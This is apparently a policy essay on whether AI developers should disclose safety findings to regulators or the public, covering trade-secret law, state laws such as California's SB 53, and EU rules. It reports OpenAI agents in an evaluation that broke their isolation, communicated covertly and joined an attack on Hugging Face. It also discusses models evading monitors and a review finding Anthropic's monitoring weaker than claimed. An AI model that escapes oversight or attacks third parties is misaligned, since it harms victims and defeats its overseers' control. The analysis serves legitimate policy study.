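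Kapczynski's *The Public History of Trade Secrets* shows that even when American courts were most hostile to regulating business, the Supreme Court rejected trade-secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know in several rulings. Kapczynski concludes from these rulings that a legislature can require a company to disclose information as a condition of selling a product, whenever the information helps to show what the product is like. That information includes the company's secret data on risks. A legislature could apply this principle to any model on the market. The principle would not cover models that developers use only internally, which are the systems outsiders know least about.

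### Freedom to associate and think

People who work together need to think aloud. An engineer tries out a half-formed idea, a colleague criticizes it, and both change their minds. If strangers could read the exchange, each might say only what would look good later. Even if the company has no inner life to protect, its employees do, and they keep the freedom to choose whom they confide in while at work. Some also hold unpopular opinions, such as that the company should stop training new models, and may fear the kind of retaliation that donors to South Africa's opposition party feared.

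This is a strong reason to protect private messages, names and early drafts. It does not justify withholding test scores, which are not anyone's private thoughts, or a release policy that the company has adopted and now applies to everyone.

Employers also use confidentiality to control what their staff say. The employees who told Axios about dangerous unreleased models spoke anonymously. Congress gave such people some protection in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which adopted a proposal from Menell's *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*. Someone who reveals a trade secret to the government in confidence, to report a suspected violation of the law, is immune from liability for the disclosure. The immunity does not cover disclosure to the public. If a company had to publish its main safety findings itself, fewer employees would have to choose between staying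 silent and leaking them.

### Candid safety work

Safety depends on people writing down bad news. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model could escape its monitoring. If the estimate might appear in a newspaper, a lawyer may soften it, or the researcher may mention it only in conversation. The company may then release a model it would otherwise have held back. Advocates of openness have to take this argument especially seriously because it is based on the public's safety, not the company's profits.

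Lyndon notes a similar problem between companies and regulators. Firms will tell an agency less if they do not expect it to keep their information confidential, but an agency that keeps it confidential has to conduct public business in secret.

How much candour a company would lose depends on what it had to publish. Having to open its internal chat logs would probably make staff much more guarded, but reporting the date, severity and outcome of each serious control failure would expose no one's frank opinion. Risk estimates fall in between. Drafts and disagreements need protection, but once a company relies on an estimate to release a model, someone has to be ready to defend it.

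A developer that must publish bad results may also prefer not to look for them. A legislature can require tests, but it cannot easily make testers imaginative or persistent, and reluctant testers may find less. This is a real drawback of publicity, but Bok worries that colleagues can be completely frank with each other and still share a mistake that an outsider might notice at once.

### Misuse and theft

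Some knowledge is dangerous to publish no matter who owns it. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer could not recall the copies. A full account of how a model designed a pathogen could serve as instructions for making it. A hostile state could use technical details that an amateur could not. Either could use a description of the developer's computer security to plan a theft.

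The argument that secrecy protects people's safety is strongest against a duty to disclose to the public, because a developer cannot choose who reads what it publishes. The argument also does not depend on the company's interests, since a charity or a government laboratory with the same weights would have the same reason to guard them. A developer may give up its own property by publishing its weights, as some do, but it cannot waive other people's safety. It may therefore have a duty, not just permission, to keep some things secret. When the feared thief is a commercial rival who would use the model just as the developer does, this is mostly the earlier argument about returns on research.

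Security is a stronger reason to withhold the details of a danger than to withhold the fact that it exists. If a developer discloses that its model gives substantial help with making biological weapons, without explaining how to get that help, attackers may learn which model to try. But legislators and other developers also learn that they have a problem. Some details are dangerous only for a time, such as those of a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed.

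The table compares how far each reason covers six kinds of developer knowledge.

| Knowledge | Returns on research | Property | Association and thought | Candour | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Strong | Strong | None | None | Strong |
| Training methods | Strong | Strong | Covers unfinished ideas | Weak | Strong if they would help a hostile state |
| Details of dangerous capabilities | Weak | Covers new testing methods | Weak | Covers testers' working notes | Strong |
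| Incident histories | Weak | Weak | Covers names and private messages | Covers staff accounts, but not the basic facts | Covers flaws that remain unfixed |
| Risk estimates | Weak | Weak | Covers individual dissent | Covers drafts, but not the estimate the company acts on | Covers only details an attacker could use |
| Safety policies | Weak | Covers new procedures | Covers drafts | Covers drafts | Covers details of the company's defences |

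### Can a danger be a trade secret?

Read literally, the definition of a trade secret seems to cover a finding that a product is dangerous, because a company can keep the finding secret and may make more money while it does.

A developer can benefit from keeping test results secret for different reasons. Suppose tests show that a new training method makes models deceptive. A rival planning to use the method would pay to know this, because it could then avoid an expensive failure. The finding could be a trade secret in the ordinary sense. Now suppose tests show that a model already on sale is deceptive. The developer profits by keeping this from its customers, who might leave, and rivals would want the finding mainly so that they could tell those customers.

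In the second case the company is hiding a defect from buyers, which is not what trade-secret law is for. Lyndon argues that this law is for disputes between competitors and is not meant to let a firm withhold information about people's exposure to a hazard. The judge and economist Richard Posner, whom Lyndon discusses, saw no good reason to give people property rights in damaging facts about themselves. But he did not consider damaging facts that someone had paid to discover, and safety tests on AI models can be expensive. Still, a rival could save money mostly by copying the data and the testing method, which the developer could often withhold while publishing the conclusion.

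*Monsanto* seems to support protecting health and safety data, because the property in that case included such data about pesticides. But Lyndon points out that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had conceded that the data were trade secrets, so the court did not have to examine whether such data generally deserve protection.

Confidentiality is difficult to protect when a warning to the public would also reveal a trade secret. After Congress made companies report their releases of toxic chemicals, a company could still hide a chemical's identity as a trade secret, but the EPA had to tell the public about the chemical's harmful effects. For many chemicals, scientists had done so little research that naming a known effect would identify the chemical. The EPA therefore let companies write "organ effects" when naming the organ would help reveal the chemical's identity. Critics replied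 that this description was medically useless.

A developer could have to choose between describing a failure accurately and protecting a training method. If only one training method is known to make models hide their reasoning in a certain way, an accurate description of that failure may reveal the method. Vaguer wording would protect the method but leave readers unable to tell what had gone wrong. South Africa's exception for product tests puts warning the public ahead of the company's commercial interests, at least for products on sale.

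A group of law professors who specialise in trade secrets took a similar position when Alaska proposed to make drillers disclose information about fracking. In a letter reproduced in Techdirt's *Why Public Interest Trumps Trade Secrecy* (2013), they accepted that the drillers might have legitimate secrets, but thought the public's interest in managing significant risks could matter more. The same priority makes sense for AI, because the people at risk had no say in the training method the developer chose.

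### Secrets that government already holds

Regulators sometimes know about a danger and don't tell the public. According to Written Description's *Christopher Morten* (2022), most people assume that federal agencies generally cannot reveal trade secrets that companies give them in confidence. The Trade Secrets Act of 1948 seems to make it a crime for officials to reveal them. In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, Morten (2023) argues that agencies have much more power to publish than this suggests.

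Techdirt's *(Corporate) Information Wants To Be Free* recounts the two cases Morten begins with. In one, from 1941, the Winthrop Chemical Company sold contaminated drugs that killed people. Winthrop told the Food and Drug Administration that it could fix the problem quietly, but the agency issued a press release describing the contamination and the factory arrangements behind it, including badly placed tablet-making machines. After the scandal, Winthrop changed its manufacturing process and replaced many of its executives.

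The other case is the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first fatal crash, the Federal Aviation Administration traced the cause to the aircraft's automatic flight-control system. Boeing and the agency withheld documents about the system from pilots' unions, independent experts and Congress on the grounds that they contained trade secrets. Then a second aircraft crashed. Techdirt adds that a congressional investigation found that publicising the results of the first inquiry could have prevented the second crash. Pilots mainly needed to know how the system behaved and how to respond, and Boeing could have told them that without publishing its software.

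Morten proposes that agencies keep "gardens" of secret information rather than publish everything. They would admit non-commercial users, such as academic researchers, and keep competitors out. This answers the argument about returns on research quite well. It protects less well against spies, since a hostile state could recruit a researcher.

What researchers may say after seeing confidential information also matters. US workplace-safety rules let some health professionals learn the identity of a secret chemical if they sign a confidentiality agreement. Lyndon objects that this stops them from freely comparing notes with others, although scientists often discover that a chemical is harmful by comparing cases. A restricted-access collection of AI test results would have the same defect unless its users could publish their conclusions.

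In *Corporate Secrecy and a Due Process Right to Access*, Baranetsky (2024) argues that courts should give people a constitutional right to some records that companies hold. Baranetsky writes partly as an advocate, being general counsel of the Center for Investigative Reporting, which has gone to court for such records. The argument builds on a 1964 article by the legal scholar Charles Reich, who wanted the law to protect welfare and other government benefits as a new kind of property. Baranetsky thinks people now need similar protection against the combined power of government and its contractors, and that it should cover information about their own lives.

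Companies would keep enough control over their secrets to encourage investment. The right of access would matter most when a company may be violating civil rights, performs a core function of government, or has taken on so many public functions that it resembles a monopoly. Baranetsky's examples include contractors that detain immigrant children and faulty algorithms that decided how much health care people needed. If a state used a developer's model to make decisions like these, the people affected would have a good claim to the records. They would not have a good claim to tests on an unreleased model, because those tests do not explain any decision about them.

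### Redactions in AI safety laws

In 2025 legislators in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois proposed to make frontier developers publish their safety policies, including how they test for catastrophic risks. Hattingh examined the four bills as they stood that September and found that all let developers black out trade secrets, as well as details whose release would endanger public safety, national security or cybersecurity.

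A developer could redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, even if the remaining text made no sense. It had to describe and justify the redactions, but only as far as it could without revealing what they protected. Outside California, officials could ask for the full text, but they did not have to. Michigan and Illinois also proposed yearly audits. The developer would choose the auditors, who might know little about trade secrets.

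Companies may use this freedom to claim secrecy for too much. Graves and Katyal (2021) find in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* that some newer secrecy claims cover information that is not a trade secret. Baranetsky cites an Oregon city that claimed Google's water use was a trade secret and therefore exempt from the state's public-records law.

Hattingh is more worried about honest redactions. A developer might invent a testing procedure so simple that a rival could copy it from a one-sentence description. The developer could then lawfully remove the whole procedure from its public policy, but readers could no longer judge how well it tests its models.

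According to Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly exempt trade secrets. Hattingh proposes that developers should not be able to cite trade secrecy to withhold anything the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them. Developers could still redact information for security reasons, and a law could expressly exempt model weights. The state's attorney general could challenge a redaction, hear the developer's objections and have the developer publish a revised version.

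Figures that Lyndon collected suggest that companies may claim secrecy less often when they have to justify it. In an informal 1975 survey of about 85,000 workplace products, companies said that 5,760, or 7%, contained secret ingredients. They claimed secrecy for 151 of 427 products thought to cause cancer, or 35%. But when companies had to report air pollution to the EPA and back up any claim of secrecy, they made only 50 claims for some 70,000 emissions. One survey covered products and the other pollution, so the need to give evidence may explain only part of the gap.

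### The industry's replies

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging in court a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish a high-level summary of their training data. The company says its valuable secrets include how it chooses and uses datasets. It also questions why the public needs the information, which it thinks most people would find unintelligible and uninteresting.

Hattingh answers that a developer can say it filters its data without revealing how. Researchers could use even a general summary to look for signs that someone had planted harmful data, or that a model had been trained on the test questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that a similar one would destroy its advantage. Hattingh concedes that the public's interest in knowing about training data is less obvious than its interest in a list of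 food ingredients, and that disclosure to regulators might satisfy some of that interest.

In *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture-capital firm a16z, Perault objects mainly to the cost of disclosure. A large company can give the work to its lawyers, but a start-up may not have any, and penalties for mistakes make even a simple report expensive. He also objects that laws would force companies to give opinions on speculative risks, which may raise a compelled-speech problem in the United States. He would require only a short fact sheet with items such as the model's release date, the languages it supports and its scores on standard tests. Companies could choose to publish more, and might compete to be the most open.

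Cost is a good reason to exempt small firms, but a weak one to exempt frontier developers, which spend far more on training models than a safety report would cost. The objection about speculation is more serious, because risk estimates depend partly on judgment. Even so, a company could report what its model did in a test without predicting what a later model might do.

Voluntary disclosure has worked to some extent. Perault cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the company's safety and security practices. But competition mainly rewards developers for publishing what makes them look careful. A company has less to gain from disclosing that its model has just got around its controls, and Perault's fact sheet would not require that disclosure.

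### How governments keep the same kinds of secrets

Governments give similar reasons for secrecy. Ministers want frank advice, and armies want to hide their plans from enemies. Yet a US agency that withholds a record has to cite a legal exemption and defend it in court if challenged. Even the protection for internal deliberations expires when a record is 25 years old.

It is hard to see why a developer's claim that candour or security requires secrecy should get less scrutiny than a general's. Officials who advise on a war need to speak frankly as much as engineers do, and a leak can get soldiers killed. If judges can examine a government's claims in private, they can examine a developer's too. King reports that Bok thought the reasons for state and military secrecy should be open to constant public discussion, even when the secrets were not.

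Someone who thinks only the state owes openness can reply that a private firm does not have to justify its secrecy. Caulfield's argument supports this reply as long as no law requires disclosure. But once a statute requires a safety report, a company that wants to leave something out is asking for an exception, just as a government agency does. It is reasonable to make the company show that the exception applies, especially since only the company knows what it has redacted.

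Companies' claims may be harder to review in one respect. Lyndon observes that in an ordinary trade-secret case, the other side is usually a competitor that can show whether the information was already known in the industry. A citizen or an official lacks that evidence, and tends to fear the damage from a wrong decision to disclose, because published information can't be made secret again. Reviewers therefore need their own technical staff and the money to pay them.

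Mokrosinska distinguishes shallow secrets, which people know are being kept, from deep secrets, which they do not know exist. If a developer blacks out a paragraph of a report and gives a reason beside it, readers know that something is missing and can challenge the omission. They cannot do this when the developer leaves a failure out of the report altogether, because they do not know that anything is missing.

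### Limits on disclosure or a bar to it

These reasons are strongest against a general right to request a company's files. Much of the material would be private correspondence, commercial plans or technical detail. A developer would have to search everything and defend thousands of separate redactions. Someone could also piece together a secret from individually harmless answers. These problems are good grounds for preferring reports with set contents, though they would not make every request unreasonable.

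The reasons against a duty to publish such reports are mostly reasons to leave certain things out of them. Weights and dangerous instructions should stay secret for security. Protecting training methods lets developers earn a return on their research, and protecting drafts and what staff tell investigators helps people speak candidly. A developer could withhold all of this and still publish how many serious failures it had, what happened in each, what risk it accepted and what evidence it relied on.

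If publishing even the basic findings made companies test so much less that people ended up in greater danger, the candour argument would leave no good reason to publish them, at least until someone found a way to keep the tests honest. The argument alone can't establish whether companies would behave this way.

Security can also justify temporary silence about a danger. If merely naming a flaw would let attackers exploit it, the developer should warn those who can fix it and delay telling everyone else. It could still say publicly that it is withholding a serious finding and when it expects to explain.

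## The view that firms should report to regulators, not to the public

Many of a developer's reasons for keeping information from the public don't apply to a trustworthy official. A rival can't copy a training method that only a regulator has read, and an attacker can't exploit a flaw described in a report that never leaves a secure office. Some people therefore favour giving the sensitive material to officials and vetted reviewers and publishing only summaries.

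One argument for this position is that regulators can act on what they learn. If models at two companies evade their monitors in the same way, each company may think it has an isolated fault. A regulator that receives both reports can see the pattern and warn other developers.

Banking is a precedent for this view, since the US Freedom of Information Act exempts reports on the supervision of banks. If depositors learned that a bank was short of cash, they might all withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail, so supervisors try to solve the problem quietly. Publicity about an unfixed flaw in an AI model could also cause the harm that a regulator is trying to prevent. The comparison is weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw.

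The middle position can appeal to people who disagree about where duties of openness come from. Those who think only the state owes openness can accept it because a legislature imposes the duty to report. Those who think the duty depends on people's need for information can accept it where a regulator can protect people's lives and health without telling them everything, though voters would still need enough information to judge the regulator.

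### California's "trust but verify" law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the idea. AI companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues hope this will produce evidence for later laws, since legislators may choose bad rules if they act too early and may leave people in danger if they wait.

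California adopted this approach in SB 53, which it enacted in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that built an equally capable model with less computing would not have to report on it. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million.

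Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
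- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Hattingh considers this allowance too broad.

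Developers report what goes wrong inside the company to the state rather than to the public. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

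SB 53 exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. It also exempts reports from employees who raise concerns. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not exempt this report, so the public should be able to get it.

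Even the officials learn less than supporters of the middle position assume. An incident report only has to give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, why it qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use. In the quarterly document, the company summarizes its own assessment. Developers must keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but the redaction rules don't give the office a right to read them.

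Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions" when it should require verified compliance. That is somewhat unfair, because developers must also follow their frameworks, publish summaries of their test results and avoid materially false statements about either. But the law does much more to make companies describe their safety work than to let anyone check it. The analysis notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required audits and created a dedicated regulatory board.

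Verification also requires experts who are independent of the companies, and there may not be many. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that the state and the companies it oversees hire from the same small group, though they don't show that anyone's advice was biased. That overlap makes it more important that outsiders can see how the office does its job.

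### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July and became the first state to require independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

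| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and its attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Same as New York |
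| Incident reports exempt from the state's records law | Yes | Yes, including copies that the office passes to other government bodies | Yes |
| First annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's faster deadline helps officials respond but gives the public nothing extra. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million in penalties for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act does not let private citizens sue over violations, so they depend on the attorney general to enforce it.

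Illinois gives the public more. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor may read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can limit note-taking. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.

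Citizens will therefore be able to read an outsider's judgment of whether the company followed the law and its own framework. They won't necessarily learn whether the framework was any good, since a company can comply perfectly with weak rules it wrote itself. They also won't be able to use the state's freedom-of-information law to get the unredacted audit reports or auditors' working papers that officials obtain, because the act exempts those documents.

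Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. If so, most Americans will depend on other states' officials, whom they did not elect, to read reports about nationwide risks.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce it were due to start a year later. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

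A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out some of the details. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. They also agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

People living in the EU can request documents that the Commission holds, including those that companies have sent it. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California and the two states that copied it do not require officials to weigh that interest when someone requests an incident report. The difference may be smaller in practice, because EU courts have let the Commission presume that some categories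 of file, such as those on company mergers, are confidential. The courts might accept the same presumption for AI incidents.

### Proposals in Congress

In September 2026 four US senators, two from each party, introduced an AI transparency bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements. The sponsors seem to have the public in mind as well as officials. In an earlier letter published by Senator Britt's office, the same four senators called developers' published reports on their models "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels" and said they help outside evaluators and consumers. Brandeis also used food labels to argue for informing the public directly.

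Other members of Congress want more verification. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require independent audits and transparency reports. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that senators have also discussed making companies show that they are taking reasonable precautions. Such a requirement would put the burden of proof on the developer but would not by itself give the public any information.

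Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in a letter urging the Senate to adopt binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do. In October the group proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes this mainly as a way to give the federal government a closer look at that work.

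None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

A federal law could change who can see incident reports. All three state laws let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California's law doesn't require one. If only a federal agency held the report, the federal Freedom of Information Act would require the agency to justify any refusal to release it.

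### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

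California's law covered this incident only if it met the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the break-in is not known to have caused. The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

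OpenAI could argue that the agents were in an evaluation designed to make them hack. California could reply that the evaluation was not designed to make them escape their isolation or attack a real company. California's reading seems better, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke the behaviour in question. It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Communicating through a channel OpenAI had not approved breaks a rule, but an agent can break a rule without hiding it.

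If the break-in did not qualify, OpenAI did not have to report it to California. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would make no difference in a similar case, because those states use the same definition. The definition also seems to exclude the false police tip and the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed, because neither is known to have injured anyone or to have involved a model deceiving Anthropic. Keeping reports confidential makes no difference for incidents like these, because firms do not have to report them even to officials.

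The table covers the case in which the break-in qualified and the model passed the computing threshold. The New York and Illinois rows describe a similar incident after those states' laws take effect.

| Law | What officials would receive | What a citizen could get |
|---|---|---|
| California | A short report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and a summary of any later assessment of risk from internal use | OpenAI's published framework, and anonymised information in an annual report from 2027 |
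| New York | The same kinds of document, with the incident report due within 72 hours | The framework, and anonymised information from 2028 |
| Illinois | An incident report to the emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, and a summary of any later risk assessment | Anonymised information by 2029, and the framework and a redacted audit from 2028 |
| EU | A report to the AI Office, within five days under the code of practice, if the rules cover a model under test inside a US company | Any published summary, and possibly parts of the report after a request |
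| Senate bill | Depends on whether the final text covers incidents and internal models | Depends on the same, and on whether developers must publish or only report |

Under all three state laws, a citizen could read what OpenAI had promised to do about such an incident, but not the report on what happened. The anonymised information might not help much. Only a few companies train models on this scale, so an accurate description of hundreds of agents attacking a well-known platform would identify OpenAI. To keep the company anonymous, the office would have to describe the incident so vaguely that readers could not tell how serious it was.

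The public learned much more from METR's investigation, months before California's first annual report was due. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed. A company with more to hide could have refused, and SB 53 would not have required it to accept outside investigators.

Officials can also make information public through the courts. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A trial could put some of OpenAI's records into evidence, but only because the state already knew enough to sue, and a settlement could keep most of the records private.

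### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Another METR investigation shows what vetted reviewers can add to a public summary. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR examined the claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

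METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

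Someone who read only the public version could therefore have judged the risk roughly correctly but trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake becomes more dangerous as models improve, because the company can no longer count on a model's limited capabilities for safety and has to rely on monitoring that is weaker than readers thought.

The review supports part of the middle position. Anthropic showed sensitive examples to an outside group without publishing them, and the reviewers corrected a misleading impression. But the public benefited only because METR could publish its conclusion. If METR had reported confidentially to a state office, the public would still have had only Anthropic's version. Because the examples remain private, readers also can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was and have to trust METR's judgment.

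The case also raises doubts about whether regulators receive enough information. California's office gets only a summary of each internal-use assessment, without the full assessment or the examples behind it. An official who reads that summary may be no better able to judge the risks than a member of the public who reads a published risk report. If official scrutiny is to replace public scrutiny, regulators need at least the access that METR had, and staff who can recognise when an example contradicts the summary.

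This single review of one company does not show how often public summaries give the wrong impression. Anthropic may also have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, but it could perhaps have said publicly that they showed weaknesses in its monitoring, without describing those weaknesses.

### Why the state's copy should be secret

Once a developer sends an incident report to a state office, the report becomes a government record, so the usual arguments for access to government records apply to it, as they would not if the company had kept it confidential. Officials decide how to respond on the public's behalf, and citizens need to know what the report contained to judge whether they decided well. This is a problem for the view that firms should report only to regulators.

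Even someone who thinks that only the state owes openness should care whether regulators keep companies' reports secret, because deciding whether to act on a warning about a dangerous model is official work. A company's right to keep its own copy of a report private does not settle whether the state may keep its copy secret.

California's constitution requires a law that limits access to public records to include findings that show what interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protection. In SB 53, the legislature justified withholding the reports by finding that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

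That is a good reason to withhold parts of a report, such as a method of attack that still works. But six months after a company has fixed the fault that let a model escape its controls, it is a poor reason to withhold the company's name, the date and the fact that the model escaped. SB 53 nevertheless exempts the whole report, with no end date.

The exemption may also be broader than the danger requires. California's records law already let agencies withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the public interest in disclosure. That test should usually allow agencies to withhold reports that would help attackers. The new exemption matters most for reports, or parts of reports, that agencies would otherwise have to disclose, and the public has the best claim to see those.

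Defenders can answer that the older test gives companies too little certainty. A developer that has to report within days cannot predict how an official or a judge will weigh the public interest two years later, so its lawyers will write as though everything will become public. A blanket exemption removes that worry about disclosure. It also lets a small office spend its time reading reports instead of defending each refusal in court.

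But a legislature could provide the same certainty with a narrower rule. It could list the facts that the office will publish about every incident, such as the company's name, the date, the type of failure, the harm and whether the developer has fixed the fault. Everything else would be exempt from disclosure. The rule could also allow the office to delay publication while attackers could still exploit a flaw. Companies would know in advance what the public would see.

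Mokrosinska's distinction between shallow and deep secrets gives defenders another argument. These secrets are shallow, because the exemption appears in a public statute and the annual report will tell people that incidents have happened. Citizens can therefore, in principle, accept rules that allow such secrets. But Mokrosinska also requires that someone hold the officials to account. SB 53 says that the office or the attorney general "may" send incident reports to the legislature, so these officials can decide whether the legislators who are supposed to oversee them see the evidence.

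Secrecy is easiest to defend for reports made by employees. A short description of a safety problem may be enough for a company to work out which employee reported it, and employees who expect this may say nothing. This is a reason to protect the employee, but it doesn't justify hiding an incident that the company itself has reported.

### Whether firms would report less

The main reply to the objection is that firms would report fewer incidents without confidentiality, so the records withheld from the public would not otherwise exist. A regulator that knows about 50 incidents and publishes none may keep people safer than one that knows about five and publishes them all.

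Although the law makes reporting compulsory, a developer has a lot of influence over whether it has anything to report. It decides how closely to monitor its models, and then whether a strange event involved "deceptive techniques" or "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe. If a report would put the company in the news, its lawyers have a reason to read these phrases narrowly. Penalties may not change that, since New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that counts as a large developer.

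Confidentiality matters even more for what a company tells officials voluntarily. Developers can choose whether to add to an incident report later, and SB 53 encourages but does not require them to report incidents involving less advanced models. An engineer who is willing to explain a failure by phone may refuse if a journalist can request the notes. This is a strong reason to keep follow-up conversations and technical explanations confidential.

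The need for candour is a weaker reason to keep the basic facts of an incident secret when the law requires the developer to report them. California promises developers complete confidentiality but asks them for little more than a paragraph. If developers will be candid only in secret, the state should ask for much more, such as the logs, the company's own analysis and access to the staff who dealt with the incident.

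Confidentiality can also make reporting worse. If nobody outside the office can compare a report with what customers, rivals or victims know, a company risks less by leaving something out. If OpenAI had published a misleading account of the break-in, Hugging Face could have corrected it publicly, but it could not correct a confidential account that it never saw. SB 53 does let members of the public report incidents, but the office must review developers' reports and need not review the public's.

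California will soon have some evidence on whether confidentiality leads companies to report fully. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish or pass on anonymised information about what employees have reported, alongside the emergency office's information about incidents. If employees describe many serious incidents that their companies did not report, confidentiality is not working well. A small number would be harder to interpret, because the companies may be reporting fully or the employees may be afraid to speak. Officials could find out which by inspecting a sample of companies' internal logs. Inspections would also verify the reports more directly than waiting for someone to complain.

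## Whether US courts allow compelled publication

Even if a US legislature agreed that developers owe the public their main safety findings and ordered them to publish, a developer could ask a court to block the order. The First Amendment restricts compelled speech, or speech that the law forces someone to make. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners for a taking, which occurs when it seizes or destroys private property. A company could therefore have a moral duty to publish something that no statute may force it to publish.

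The main AI case so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's law on training data. Judges are applying rules from earlier cases about lawyers' advertisements, drug prices and pesticides.

### The right to stay silent

In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that freedom of speech includes "the right to refrain from speaking at all". Later rulings extended this right to companies and to plain statements of fact. Courts therefore normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say, and few laws survive it.

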